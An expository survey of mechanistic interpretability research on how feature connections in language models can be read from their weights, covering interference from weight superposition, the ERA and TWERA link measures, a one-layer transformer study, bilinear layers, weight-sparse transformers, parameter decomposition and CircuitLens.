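Some strong connections are computed correctly from the model's weights but don't correspond to anything the model learned to do. They exist because thousands of features have to share the much smaller number of dimensions in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the tokens with the strongest direct links to a feature that fires on "all" include "Penh" and "Gaulle", but neither activates it. A feature for FAQ pages also has a strong link to a feature for insects that live on plants.

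### Links that come from sharing dimensions

Suppose a circuit only has to copy five features, so that when feature 1 is on, output 1 comes on and the other four outputs stay off. If every feature had its own dimension, the virtual weight between each feature and its own output would be 1, and every other virtual weight would be 0. Suppose instead that the features are stored as the five arrows from the earlier example, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, and the circuit reads and writes each feature along its arrow. Each virtual weight is then the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A feature's weight to its own output is still 1, but its weights to the two neighbouring outputs are 0.31 and its weights to the two on the far side are −0.81, so 20 of the 25 weights are unwanted.

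Training can't remove these unwanted links one at a time, because five writing vectors and five reading vectors in a plane contain only 20 numbers, too few to set 25 links independently. The circuit still works as long as few features are active at once. When features share dimensions, the links between them do too, which Anthropic's researchers call weight superposition. Better features wouldn't remove the unwanted links, since the five in this example are already the right ones.

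### A toy model with a known answer

To study such links, one needs a network whose proper links are known in advance. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, generate data from the rule

y = ReLU(A x + v)

and train a small network to imitate it:

h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The input x and the output y each have 128 features, and h has only 16 numbers. The matrix A holds the true links and is divided into eight blocks of 16 features. Links occur only within a block, and only about a tenth of the possible links there are present, so A has roughly 200 true links out of 16,384 possible ones. The network's links are the entries of U = W_up W_down, and nearly all of them will be nonzero.

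In the trained network, true links and interference overlap in size, so no size cutoff can separate them. Olah and colleagues had seen hints of the same overlap in the one-layer language model of *Towards Monosemanticity*, in the links from a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) to output tokens. They chose the toy model's settings to reproduce that overlap, so the toy model shows that weight superposition can produce the overlap, but not how common the overlap is. They found no settings in which all the patterns they wanted survived training to convergence, and they ask readers to treat the whole note like a colleague's preliminary results, with low confidence.

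Two other experiments help show what interference looks like. The first compared two training runs, from different random starts, of a simpler network that only copies its inputs. The real links were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference links in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The second used a network whose features came in two groups that never occurred together. The links between the groups varied more than the links within them, and some were very large and negative. A likely reason is that an unwanted link adds no error if its two features never occur together, so training doesn't shrink it.

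That would also explain why many of the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues join features that never fired together. This finding comes from the connections of 1,000 features active on addition problems. Ameisen and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive, because a larger sample of text might contain a rare token where such a connection matters.

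An interference weight can be defined in more than one way. Under one definition, interference is the difference between the observed link and the ideal link that training would produce if it could set every link separately. If the observed link is 0.8 and the ideal is 0.5, the interference is 0.3. Under another definition, a link is interference if removing it alone lowers the network's loss or leaves it unchanged. By this test, the 0.8 link counts as real if the network does worse without it.

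Both definitions have problems. A network free to set every link might learn connections that the compressed one never represented, so the ideal links may not describe the network under study. The removal test removes links one at a time, although removing several together can have a different effect. Both definitions also take a lot of computation to apply. A dictionary of ten million features has tens of trillions of possible links, and Olah and colleagues worry that they will eventually need billions of features.

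Recovering the ideal links by algebra, as engineers reconstruct a compressed signal, works only if the compressed weights are a sum of the original ones. Olah and colleagues give a case in which they are not. Suppose two features both have to be doubled, and the network stores them as opposite directions along a single dimension. A single weight of 2 then doubles both features, whereas summing the original weights would give 4.

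### Weighting links by how often they are used

A cheaper option is to keep the virtual weights but multiply each one by a measure of how often its two features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues use two such measures. The expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

ERA = E[1(a_down > 0) × a_up] × V

V is the virtual weight, a_up and a_down are the activations of the upstream and downstream features, and E is the average over a large sample of tokens. The term 1(a_down > 0) equals 1 when the downstream feature is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the upstream feature's average contribution to the downstream feature while the downstream feature is active.

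Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the downstream feature fires strongly. They call it the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = (E[a_down × a_up] / E[a_down]) × V

Suppose a downstream feature fires on only two tokens in a sample of 1,000, once with activation 8 and once with activation 2. Four made-up upstream features would score as follows.

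| Upstream feature | Virtual weight | Its activation on the first token | Its activation on the second token | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.010 | 8 |
| G | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | 0.010 | 2 |
| H | 0.1 | 60 | 60 | 0.012 | 6 |
| K | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature K has the largest virtual weight, but it is never active when the downstream feature is, so both ERA and TWERA remove it. F and G have the same ERA, but TWERA ranks F higher because F is active when the downstream feature fires strongly.

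Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature of the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. When they sorted the connections by TWERA, most of the unrelated features dropped off the list, but two related ones remained: another feature for game names and a feature for ultimate frisbee.

They also report a flaw, which feature H in the table illustrates. Its virtual weight is 25 times smaller than G's, yet its TWERA is three times as large, because H is very active. Many extremely small virtual weights get a high TWERA in the same way, so besides removing interference, the measure can change which links rank highest. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If an upstream feature always keeps the downstream one switched off, the two never fire together, and both ERA and TWERA are zero however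 important the link is.

The other drawback is that the result now depends on a dataset. If the sample had missed the token on which F fired, F's score would have been zero. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object to TWERA because the attraction of reading weights was that it required no corpus, and a sample of text can easily miss what a rare feature responds to.

We can also narrow down the links without a corpus. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the links to features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining links made sense. But this requires already knowing which subject a feature belongs to, which is what we are supposed to learn from its label.

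Olah and colleagues tested four measures that are quick to compute on their toy model: the raw virtual weight, ERA, TWERA and how often two features fire together. They counted a link as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The results looked better when they scored a measure by how much of the benefit to the loss it captured rather than by how many real links it found, because real links differ greatly in importance.

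Learned measures may do better still. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy model, changing only that W_down stays fixed during training. Without altering the trained network, their method learns a score for each link so that the loss stays low when varying numbers of the lowest-scoring links are weakened or switched off. Both this method and an existing gradient-based one identified the real links far better than the four low-compute measures. Keeping only the links that their method scored highest brought the loss below that of the intact network, so the interference had been raising the loss. However, the toy model has only 16,384 links, and learning a score for every link would be hard for a large dictionary.

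### Every link in a one-layer language model

In a toy model, the true links are known because its designers specified them. To find interference in a model trained on text, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, built a transformer small enough that they could compute every virtual weight in it. It has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens. It has no normalization, so the virtual weights are exact and need no rescaling.

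A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP layer, and its reconstruction error is kept separately. The model can then be written as links between tokens, positions, features and logits. Tokens and positions together make 5,120 possible inputs, and multiplying the sizes of the linked groups gives the number of links between them.

| Links | Millions |
|---|---|
| From inputs directly to logits | 21.0 |
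| From inputs directly to features | 21.0 |
| From features to logits | 16.8 |
| From inputs to logits, through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| From inputs to features, through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Between pairs of inputs, setting the attention scores of four heads | 104.9 |

The transformer has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 per parameter, so training can't have set each virtual weight separately.

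The links from tokens to logits matter especially for the argument because tokens don't depend on a dictionary. If one of these links makes no sense, a poorly trained dictionary can't be the cause, as it could be for a strange link between two features.

Turner and colleagues found such a link in the way the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the strongest direct link from "IN" to the logits is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set.

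Other parts of the model also strongly boost wrong tokens. The direct path, which includes the effect of position, boosts "Mrs" most. Attention boosts "ely" most, although the text so far is in capitals, and the MLP layer boosts "ATION" most, which would end the word as "ACETYLCHOLINATION". The model correctly predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly high. The strongest connection on each path, taken alone, would not reveal this prediction.

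### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues sort links with two measurements. A link's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the amounts that the link adds to each logit, and p lists the probabilities the model gives to each token. Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the link. If the link targets a single logit j, it simplifies to

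effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where w is the virtual weight and s is the activation of the source, which is 1 when the source is a token that is present.

The factor p_j(1 − p_j) is close to zero for a token to which the model gives a very low probability. Suppose "IN" has a link of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001, and a link of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3. Each time "IN" appears, the first link has an effectiveness of about 0.00045 and the second about 0.105. The weaker link is over 200 times as effective because the rest of the model makes the first token very unlikely.

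Effectiveness doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. For that, Turner and colleagues use *helpfulness*, the average rise in the loss when they remove the link:

helpfulness = E[loss without the link − loss with the link]

A positive value means that the model does worse without the link. For a link to a single logit, the rise on one token is

ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

with the final sw included only if token j really comes next. If token j doesn't come next, only the logarithm remains, and for a positive link it is always negative, so removing the link lowers the loss. A positive link to a token that never comes next can therefore only do harm. In the made-up example, removing the link of 3 lowers the loss by about 0.0001 each time. Removing the link of 1 lowers it by 0.21 when the other token doesn't come next, but raises it by 0.79 when it does. If that token follows "IN"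 30% of the time, the link has an average helpfulness of 0.09.

Most links help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell whether one is helpful on average. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for every link across about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little compute to measure only for links that target the logits directly, so they estimated it for the whole model from random samples of links across a billion tokens.

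The link from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective links from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. When Turner and colleagues re-sorted the links from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often. The other top links were to pronounceable endings in capital letters.

Raw size is a poor way to tell links apart, partly because the sizes are so similar. The typical virtual weight is about a third of the largest, while the typical effectiveness is about one ten-thousandth of the highest.

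Sometimes the largest weights make sense without correction. For example, a feature for Chinese text has its strongest links to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, and its strongest negative links suppress tokens such as "European". Sorting by effectiveness barely changes that list. But a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights on Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these links down the list, though some harmful links remain mixed in with the helpful ones near the top.

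### The newline feature

The hardest part of labeling a feature is describing what activates it. Feature 1254 fires strongly on line breaks and weakly on some other whitespace. Its strongest activations all come from blocks of repeated declarations in programming languages such as Java and C#.

The feature's strongest positive links from the inputs come from positions in the text, as if it detected how far into a document the model had read. The newline token has only a weak positive link, far down the list, and the strongest negative links come from whitespace tokens. A label based on the strongest positive links would wrongly describe the feature as a position detector.

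The position links cancel out because position also reaches the feature through attention. As the direct contribution rises, the one through attention falls by almost the same amount (the slope between the two is −0.993). Their sum is nearly constant and never exceeds about 30% of the amount required for the feature to fire.

When Turner and colleagues ranked the links by effectiveness, the newline token and the negative links from whitespace ranked highest. That led them to examine the remaining input, which attention brings from earlier tokens such as "public". Inside code, line breaks and other whitespace receive about the same amount of this input, but the direct link pushes the feature down only on the other whitespace. As a made-up example, suppose the feature fires above 10 and attention contributes 12 inside code. A newline adds 0.5, bringing the total to 12.5, so the feature fires.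 Another whitespace token subtracts 6, leaving 6, so the feature stays off.

ERA would give that negative link a score of zero, since the feature is off whenever the whitespace token is present. For links into features, Turner and colleagues therefore compare the feature's activation f with what it would have been without the link:

Δf = f − JumpReLU(f_pre − sw)

f_pre is the feature's total input before the threshold. In the example, f is 0, and without the link of −6 the input would be 12, so Δf is −12. The link gets full credit for keeping the feature off.

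Effectiveness gave only part of the explanation. It distinguished the connections that separate line breaks from other whitespace, but the researchers had to work out themselves that the main input comes through attention.

### How many links can go

Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 links across the full range of effectiveness to see how these patterns hold across the whole model. The least effective links have almost no effect on the loss. The middle of the range contains both helpful and harmful links, while the very top contains only helpful ones. Within each of the six kinds of link, the most helpful link has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

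They then removed links from the model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text it was not trained on. The intact model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for random guessing among the 4,096 tokens.

| Share of links removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Even with 85% of the links removed, the model keeps more than 98% of its advantage over guessing. The study rounds the increase in loss up to 0.1 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. Removing links by raw size did much worse at every level. But performance suffers badly if only 1% of the links remain, which is about as many as the transformer has parameters.

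Most of the links that could be removed do almost nothing, but a great many others have an effect. In a random sample of 7,765 links, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. Some of those values may be noise, but tens of percent of the links were still helpful after the researchers excluded any whose confidence interval included zero. That leaves tens of millions of links to interpret in a one-layer model.

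Fewer links are needed if one accepts some loss. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the links account for 90% of the summed helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. Even 2.4% is about eight million links, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. The estimate adds up the effects of removing links one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing millions at once. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring links would shrink the number much. They suspect instead that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing this model.

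### What this means for labels

Weight superposition causes two kinds of error in labels written from connections. A label can include connections that do nothing, as it would if it summarized "IN" by its strongest output. It can also miss connections that matter, such as the one from the newline token.

A stricter size cutoff won't fix both. WeightLens keeps only links that are outliers in size, but any cutoff low enough to keep the link from "IN" to "E" would also keep the stronger one to "utions". WeightLens also runs the model on each candidate token alone, which would catch a false input like "Penh". But this test would probably reject the newline token too, because with no code before the line break, attention has no earlier code to draw information from. The test also doesn't check the tokens that a feature promotes.

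Logit projections may be the easiest lists to repair. For links from features to logits, effectiveness needs only running averages, which one pass over a corpus can collect for all links at once. A labeling program could sort promoted tokens by effectiveness before passing them to a language model, though the list would no longer come from the weights alone. For links between features in large models, Turner and colleagues expect their measurements to take too much compute and point to less demanding ones such as ERA and TWERA, which they found gave similar results.

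How far the one-layer model's results apply to larger models is less certain. The model was still improving when training stopped after only about 98 million tokens, and some of its interference might have faded with more training. The pattern of interference in the toy models also changed with longer training. In addition, some of the transcoder's features are polysemantic. On the other hand, larger models have to fit far more features into their residual streams, and the 18-layer model has many unused links, as weight superposition would predict.

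The larger gap is that a model with one MLP layer has no links from earlier transcoder features to later ones. Turner and colleagues' results therefore apply directly to de-embeddings and logit projections, but not to the links used to label one feature from another. The evidence for those links comes from the 18-layer sample, which records whether two features ever fired together but not whether the link between them helped the model.

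## Can a model be taken apart so that its connections are easier to read?

Turner and colleagues suspected that tokens and transcoder features were the wrong units for describing their one-layer model. Other researchers have tried to make the links easier to read. Two groups trained language models with more readable weights, and a third split a trained model's weights into small pieces. All three read links from the model's own layers instead of replacing the MLP with a transcoder.

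### Links between pairs of features

Two SAE features have no fixed link through an ordinary MLP layer because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to what it reads. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained models without that function. In many current models, an MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In a bilinear layer, it multiplies the two sums directly:

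neuron output = (w · x) × (v · x)

Here x is the stream entering the layer, and w and v are the neuron's two weight vectors. Multiplied out, this is a sum of terms, each of which is a product of two entries of x and a fixed coefficient. Adding up many neurons gives another sum of the same kind. The layer's output along any direction u is therefore exactly

output along u = xᵀ Q x

The matrix Q has one coefficient for each pair of inputs and is the same for every text.

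Suppose the layer takes only two inputs, n for negation and s for a gloomy mood, and one neuron multiplies them. Q then has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places, and the output is n × s. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is 0. A layer like this can also detect in one step that two digits sum to 5, which a transcoder feature can't do. It can give positive weights to the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3), and zero weight to (1, 3) and (2, 4).

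If the inputs are SAE features, each pair of input features has a fixed link to each output feature. The link's strength is d_iᵀ Q d_j, where d_i and d_j are the decoder vectors of the two input features and Q is the matrix for the output feature's encoder vector. But a dictionary of 2,048 input features, the size Pearce and colleagues used for their smallest language model, has about 2.1 million pairs for every output feature.

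They reduce this number with an eigendecomposition, which rewrites the same output as a sum of squares:

output along u = λ₁ (v₁ · x)² + λ₂ (v₂ · x)² + …

Each v is an input direction (an eigenvector), and each λ is its weight (an eigenvalue). In the example, the eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71) with eigenvalue ½ and (0.71, −0.71) with eigenvalue −½. If only negation is present, they contribute 0.25 and −0.25, which cancel. If both inputs are 1, they contribute 1 and 0.

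Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature fires on words like "not" and "never" and promotes "good", "safe" and "nice". Its strongest links come from pairs of features, one for negation and one that promotes words like "bad". Neither kind has much effect alone. For example, if a boy in a story has lost his dog, the mood would favour "sad" as the next word, but after "he was not" this feature would promote a happier word. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest, and their eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 at large activations.

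The researchers say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested many features in this model and in two larger ones with 162 million and 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. These figures depend on the SAE. In one comparison, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed its reconstruction error. A high correlation shows only that a feature depends on few directions, which a person may still be unable to interpret.

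Bilinear models perform slightly worse than models with the usual layers. On the same amount of text, a bilinear model of about 30 million parameters reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a model with the usual layers. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for the other. Pearce and colleagues also gradually removed the nonlinear function from TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the function.

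But the exact formula covers only one layer. With two bilinear layers, the output depends on products of up to four inputs, so there are far more combinations to examine. The links between SAE features are also only as accurate as the SAEs.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reduced the number of connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

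A neuron with so few weights can read from and write to only a few channels, the researchers' term for the individual numbers in the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels, so single channels and neurons often correspond to simple concepts. Researchers can label them directly, without a dictionary.

Many virtual weights also become exactly zero. Suppose one neuron writes to four of 2,048 channels and a later neuron reads from four. If the channels were chosen at random, the two neurons would have less than a 1% chance of sharing one. In an ordinary model, nearly every neuron uses every channel, so nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight.

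One of the circuits decides whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token that opens the string. One has positive inputs from both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

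This explanation uses nine weights. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without any examples of the task, but they didn't try this. They wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, used an automatic method to find the smallest part of the model that could still do each task, and spent about a day interpreting each of three circuits. They chose these three because they seemed simple.

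The other two circuits would be harder to find from the weights alone. In a circuit that counts how deeply Python lists are nested, the six main channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task.

Still, the researchers correctly predicted a mistake from their account of the counting circuit. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so a long list should dilute the signal. On long nested lists, the model did close too few brackets, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the account because the researchers made the prediction before testing it.

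In the main measurement, which covers all 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Removing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing the circuit badly damaged that performance. But Gao and colleagues used size as a stand-in for how understandable a circuit is, and they acknowledge that the two aren't the same.

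Sparse models have a much larger disadvantage than bilinear layers, because they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers haven't been able to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. In one test, a string in the code opened with a double quotation mark. They set the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark to the value it has for a single mark, then translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test,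 on the ends of lines of code, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

### Splitting the weights of a finished model

A third method leaves the model as it is. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices that they call subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads along one vector, V, and writes along another, U, like a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. But the subcomponents have to add up to the model's weights, apart from a small remainder, while a transcoder only has to produce similar outputs.

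There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Adversarial parameter decomposition looks for a split in which few subcomponents matter on any given token. A second network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance on each token, from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the subcomponent can be weakened or removed there without changing the model's output. During training, the researchers weaken the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, and also by amounts set by an optimizer to change the predictions as much as possible. The training penalises any resulting change in the predictions, as well as having many important subcomponents.

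Removing the unimportant subcomponents, in any combination, must not change the model's output. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same logit on some token. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 3, so both count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers but left out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were important on each token.

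The subcomponents get their labels mainly from text, as SAE features do. The researchers look at the tokens on which a subcomponent is active or important, and also use an automated labeler, which missed that two subcomponents respond mainly to the tokens just after the first token of a text. They measure how coherent the activating texts are by having a language model try to pick out the one text in a set that doesn't activate the subcomponent. After the researchers dropped importance values below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well on this test as features of transcoders trained layer by layer.

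The links between subcomponents are most readable in attention. A head's score for two tokens depends on the product of its query and key matrices. If both matrices are sums of subcomponents, the product is a sum over pairs, one from each matrix. The strength of a pair is

strength = (‖V_Q‖ U_Q)ᵀ R (‖V_K‖ U_K)

U_Q and V_Q belong to the query subcomponent, U_K and V_K to the key subcomponent, and R is the rotation that encodes the distance between the two tokens. The bars stand for a vector's length. The formula gives a fixed number for each head and distance, apart from the sign, which the researchers take from data because a subcomponent can read a direction positively or negatively. The model's second attention layer uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs, few enough for a person to look through. Transcoder features form far more pairs.

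One query subcomponent in that layer is active on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but on many of these verbs it isn't important. Looking through the texts, the researchers noticed that it usually matters after "it", "there" or "here", but not after "she" or "they". The reason is visible in the weights, where its two strongest links that vary with distance are to a key subcomponent for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". When one of these words appears earlier in the text, the head attends from the verb to that word. Together, these query-key pairs detect constructions such as "it is" and "there seems". The detector is crude, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

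Splitting the weights doesn't change the model, but the resulting description is less accurate. The table gives the loss when the subcomponents replace the original matrices without the remainder, and the fraction of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
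| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A model that keeps only the important subcomponents performs about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. That may still compare well with other methods. By the same measure, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features, though the comparison is rough because the models are so different.

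The subcomponents are less robust than they were trained to be. When an optimizer took 20 steps to find the most damaging way to weaken supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the predictions differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25.3, so weakening some of these subcomponents together can still severely distort the predictions. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such attacks wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

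### Does reading the weights tell you what a component does?

The clearest success comes from a bilinear image classifier. An interpretability challenge asked researchers to work out the rule behind a network that labels pictures of handwritten digits "True" or "False". The rule was to label a picture "True" if it resembled a particular image of a 1, or that image with light and dark swapped. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed its weights for the difference between the two labels. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector, drawn as a picture, showed the target image. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint about what to look for.

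Pearce and colleagues already knew the answer, though, and their method doesn't work on the network in the original challenge. The test is also easier than any in a language model, because an eigenvector over pixels is a picture that anyone can recognise, while an eigenvector in a residual stream is a list of numbers. To interpret the eigenvectors in their language model, they needed SAE features, whose meanings came from text.

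In the language examples, the researchers also knew from text what the neighbouring components respond to, and then used the weights to explain how they combine. Dunefsky and colleagues set a harder test for transcoder features by guessing a feature's meaning before reading the passages that activate it.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two subcomponents of one attention layer whose function can be inferred from the weights but not from activating text. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, so a list of passages would show only that both are nearly always on. The weights show that the pair interacts strongly when two tokens are close together and weakly or negatively when they are far apart. The researchers inferred that the pair makes each token attend to the tokens just before it. When they removed the query subcomponent, attention to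 recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query subcomponents had almost no effect.

The same query subcomponent also has strong links over longer distances to a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks. Its role changes from one partner to the next, so a label for it has to mention its partners. Transcoders of MLP layers can't describe this role because they don't decompose the attention layers.

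Transcoders have an advantage inside the MLP layers because they replace the neurons, which keeps their links the same for every text. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues split up keeps its ordinary neurons, so the links that pass through them depend on the text. To trace longer chains, the researchers draw attribution graphs for particular prompts.

Whether subcomponents need fewer active parts than transcoders depends on how researchers train each method. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, with each method trained in its usual way, subcomponents gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested both methods on the same range of objectives, although transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained for.

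Dictionary size matters less for subcomponents than for transcoder features. The method used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents at every capacity tested, from half to four times the original. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and the researchers found that larger dictionaries split existing features into narrower ones. Each split gives anyone labeling features by their connections more links to read, and the labels would also depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

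WeightLens counts the transcoder features that can be labeled from their weights. The nearest equivalent for weight-sparse models is *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which tests whether single weights can be explained. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed in sparse models trained on Python code and simple stories, but not in ordinary models. A neuron or channel with several explainable weights still needs a label that accounts for all of them.

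## How are features that depend on context explained by their connections?

Some features fire on a token only in certain contexts, like the GPT-2 feature for the participle "caught" and the Gemma-2-2B feature for plotting code. WeightLens discards tokens such as "plots" because they don't activate the feature by themselves. A looser test wouldn't help, because the feature fires on the same token in some texts but not others, so no list of tokens can describe it reliably.

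The missing information usually comes from earlier tokens, through attention heads. In the toy model used earlier, feature A on an earlier token can reach feature D through a head, with a fixed link of 1. Suppose the current token contributes 5 to D directly, and D's bias is −6. With only that token, the total is −1 and D is off. If A fires at 4 on an earlier token and the head gives that token an attention weight of 0.5, A adds 2, and D fires at 1. In a longer text, the head may spread its attention over more tokens, and the weight on A's token might drop to 0.2. A then adds only 0.8, the total is −0.2, and D is off.

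The fixed link is 1 in all three texts, but the attention weight changes with the text. The earlier token can also be far away, as Arora and colleagues found for most neurons beyond the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Vision models have similar features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature for despair that fires most strongly on a patch of floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the picture cause it to fire.

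### How CircuitLens works

Golimblevskaia and colleagues designed CircuitLens for features that depend on context. Like the usual labeling procedure, it starts from passages on which the feature fires, but it uses the feature's connections on each passage to select the parts that the explainer model reads.

The usual sample favours the strongest activations, so it can miss a feature's less common uses. CircuitLens runs the model over 24 million tokens, records the feature's highest activation in each passage, and sorts these values into 20 bins. It then draws 100 passages at random, giving each one the weight

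w = 1 / n^0.9

where n is the number of activations in its bin. Suppose the bin of the weakest activations holds 10,000 passages and the bin of the strongest holds 10. If every passage had the same chance, the first one drawn would be 1,000 times as likely to come from the weak bin. With these weights, it is only twice as likely.

For each passage, CircuitLens uses Dunefsky and colleagues' formula to compute how much each earlier token contributed to the feature's activation through each attention head. It keeps the pairs of head and token whose contributions are outliers and masks the rest of the passage. This leaves the token on which the feature fired and the tokens that drove it through attention.

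The formula traces only one step back, from the feature to the token that a head read. That token's residual stream may contain information that another head moved there from an earlier token. This probably happened in the blind study of the citation feature, where a surname feature seems to have fired on the comma after the name. A token that remains after the masking may therefore matter only because it holds information from an earlier token.

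CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effect on the output. It has the model continue the passage for up to 15 tokens, computes how much the feature contributed to the logit of each new token, and marks the tokens the feature influenced. Features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the output, and when they did, they usually affected only the first new token. Deeper features also had most of their influence on the first new token, but some affected phrases of several tokens.

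The next step groups the passages by what drove the feature. For each passage, CircuitLens lists the upstream features that contributed strongly, together with the attention heads and how far back each head reached. It drops any contributor that appears in too few passages. The overlap between two lists is their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of contributors they share divided by the number that appear in either:

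J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one passage has five contributors, another has four, and they share three, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. If they share two, it is 2/7, or about 0.29.

A clustering method called DBSCAN then groups passages that have enough close neighbours and leaves out isolated passages as outliers. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance. Golimblevskaia and colleagues set the distance limit to 0.7. If distance is 1 minus the similarity, as is usual, the two passages that share three contributors count as neighbours, and the two that share two are slightly too far apart.

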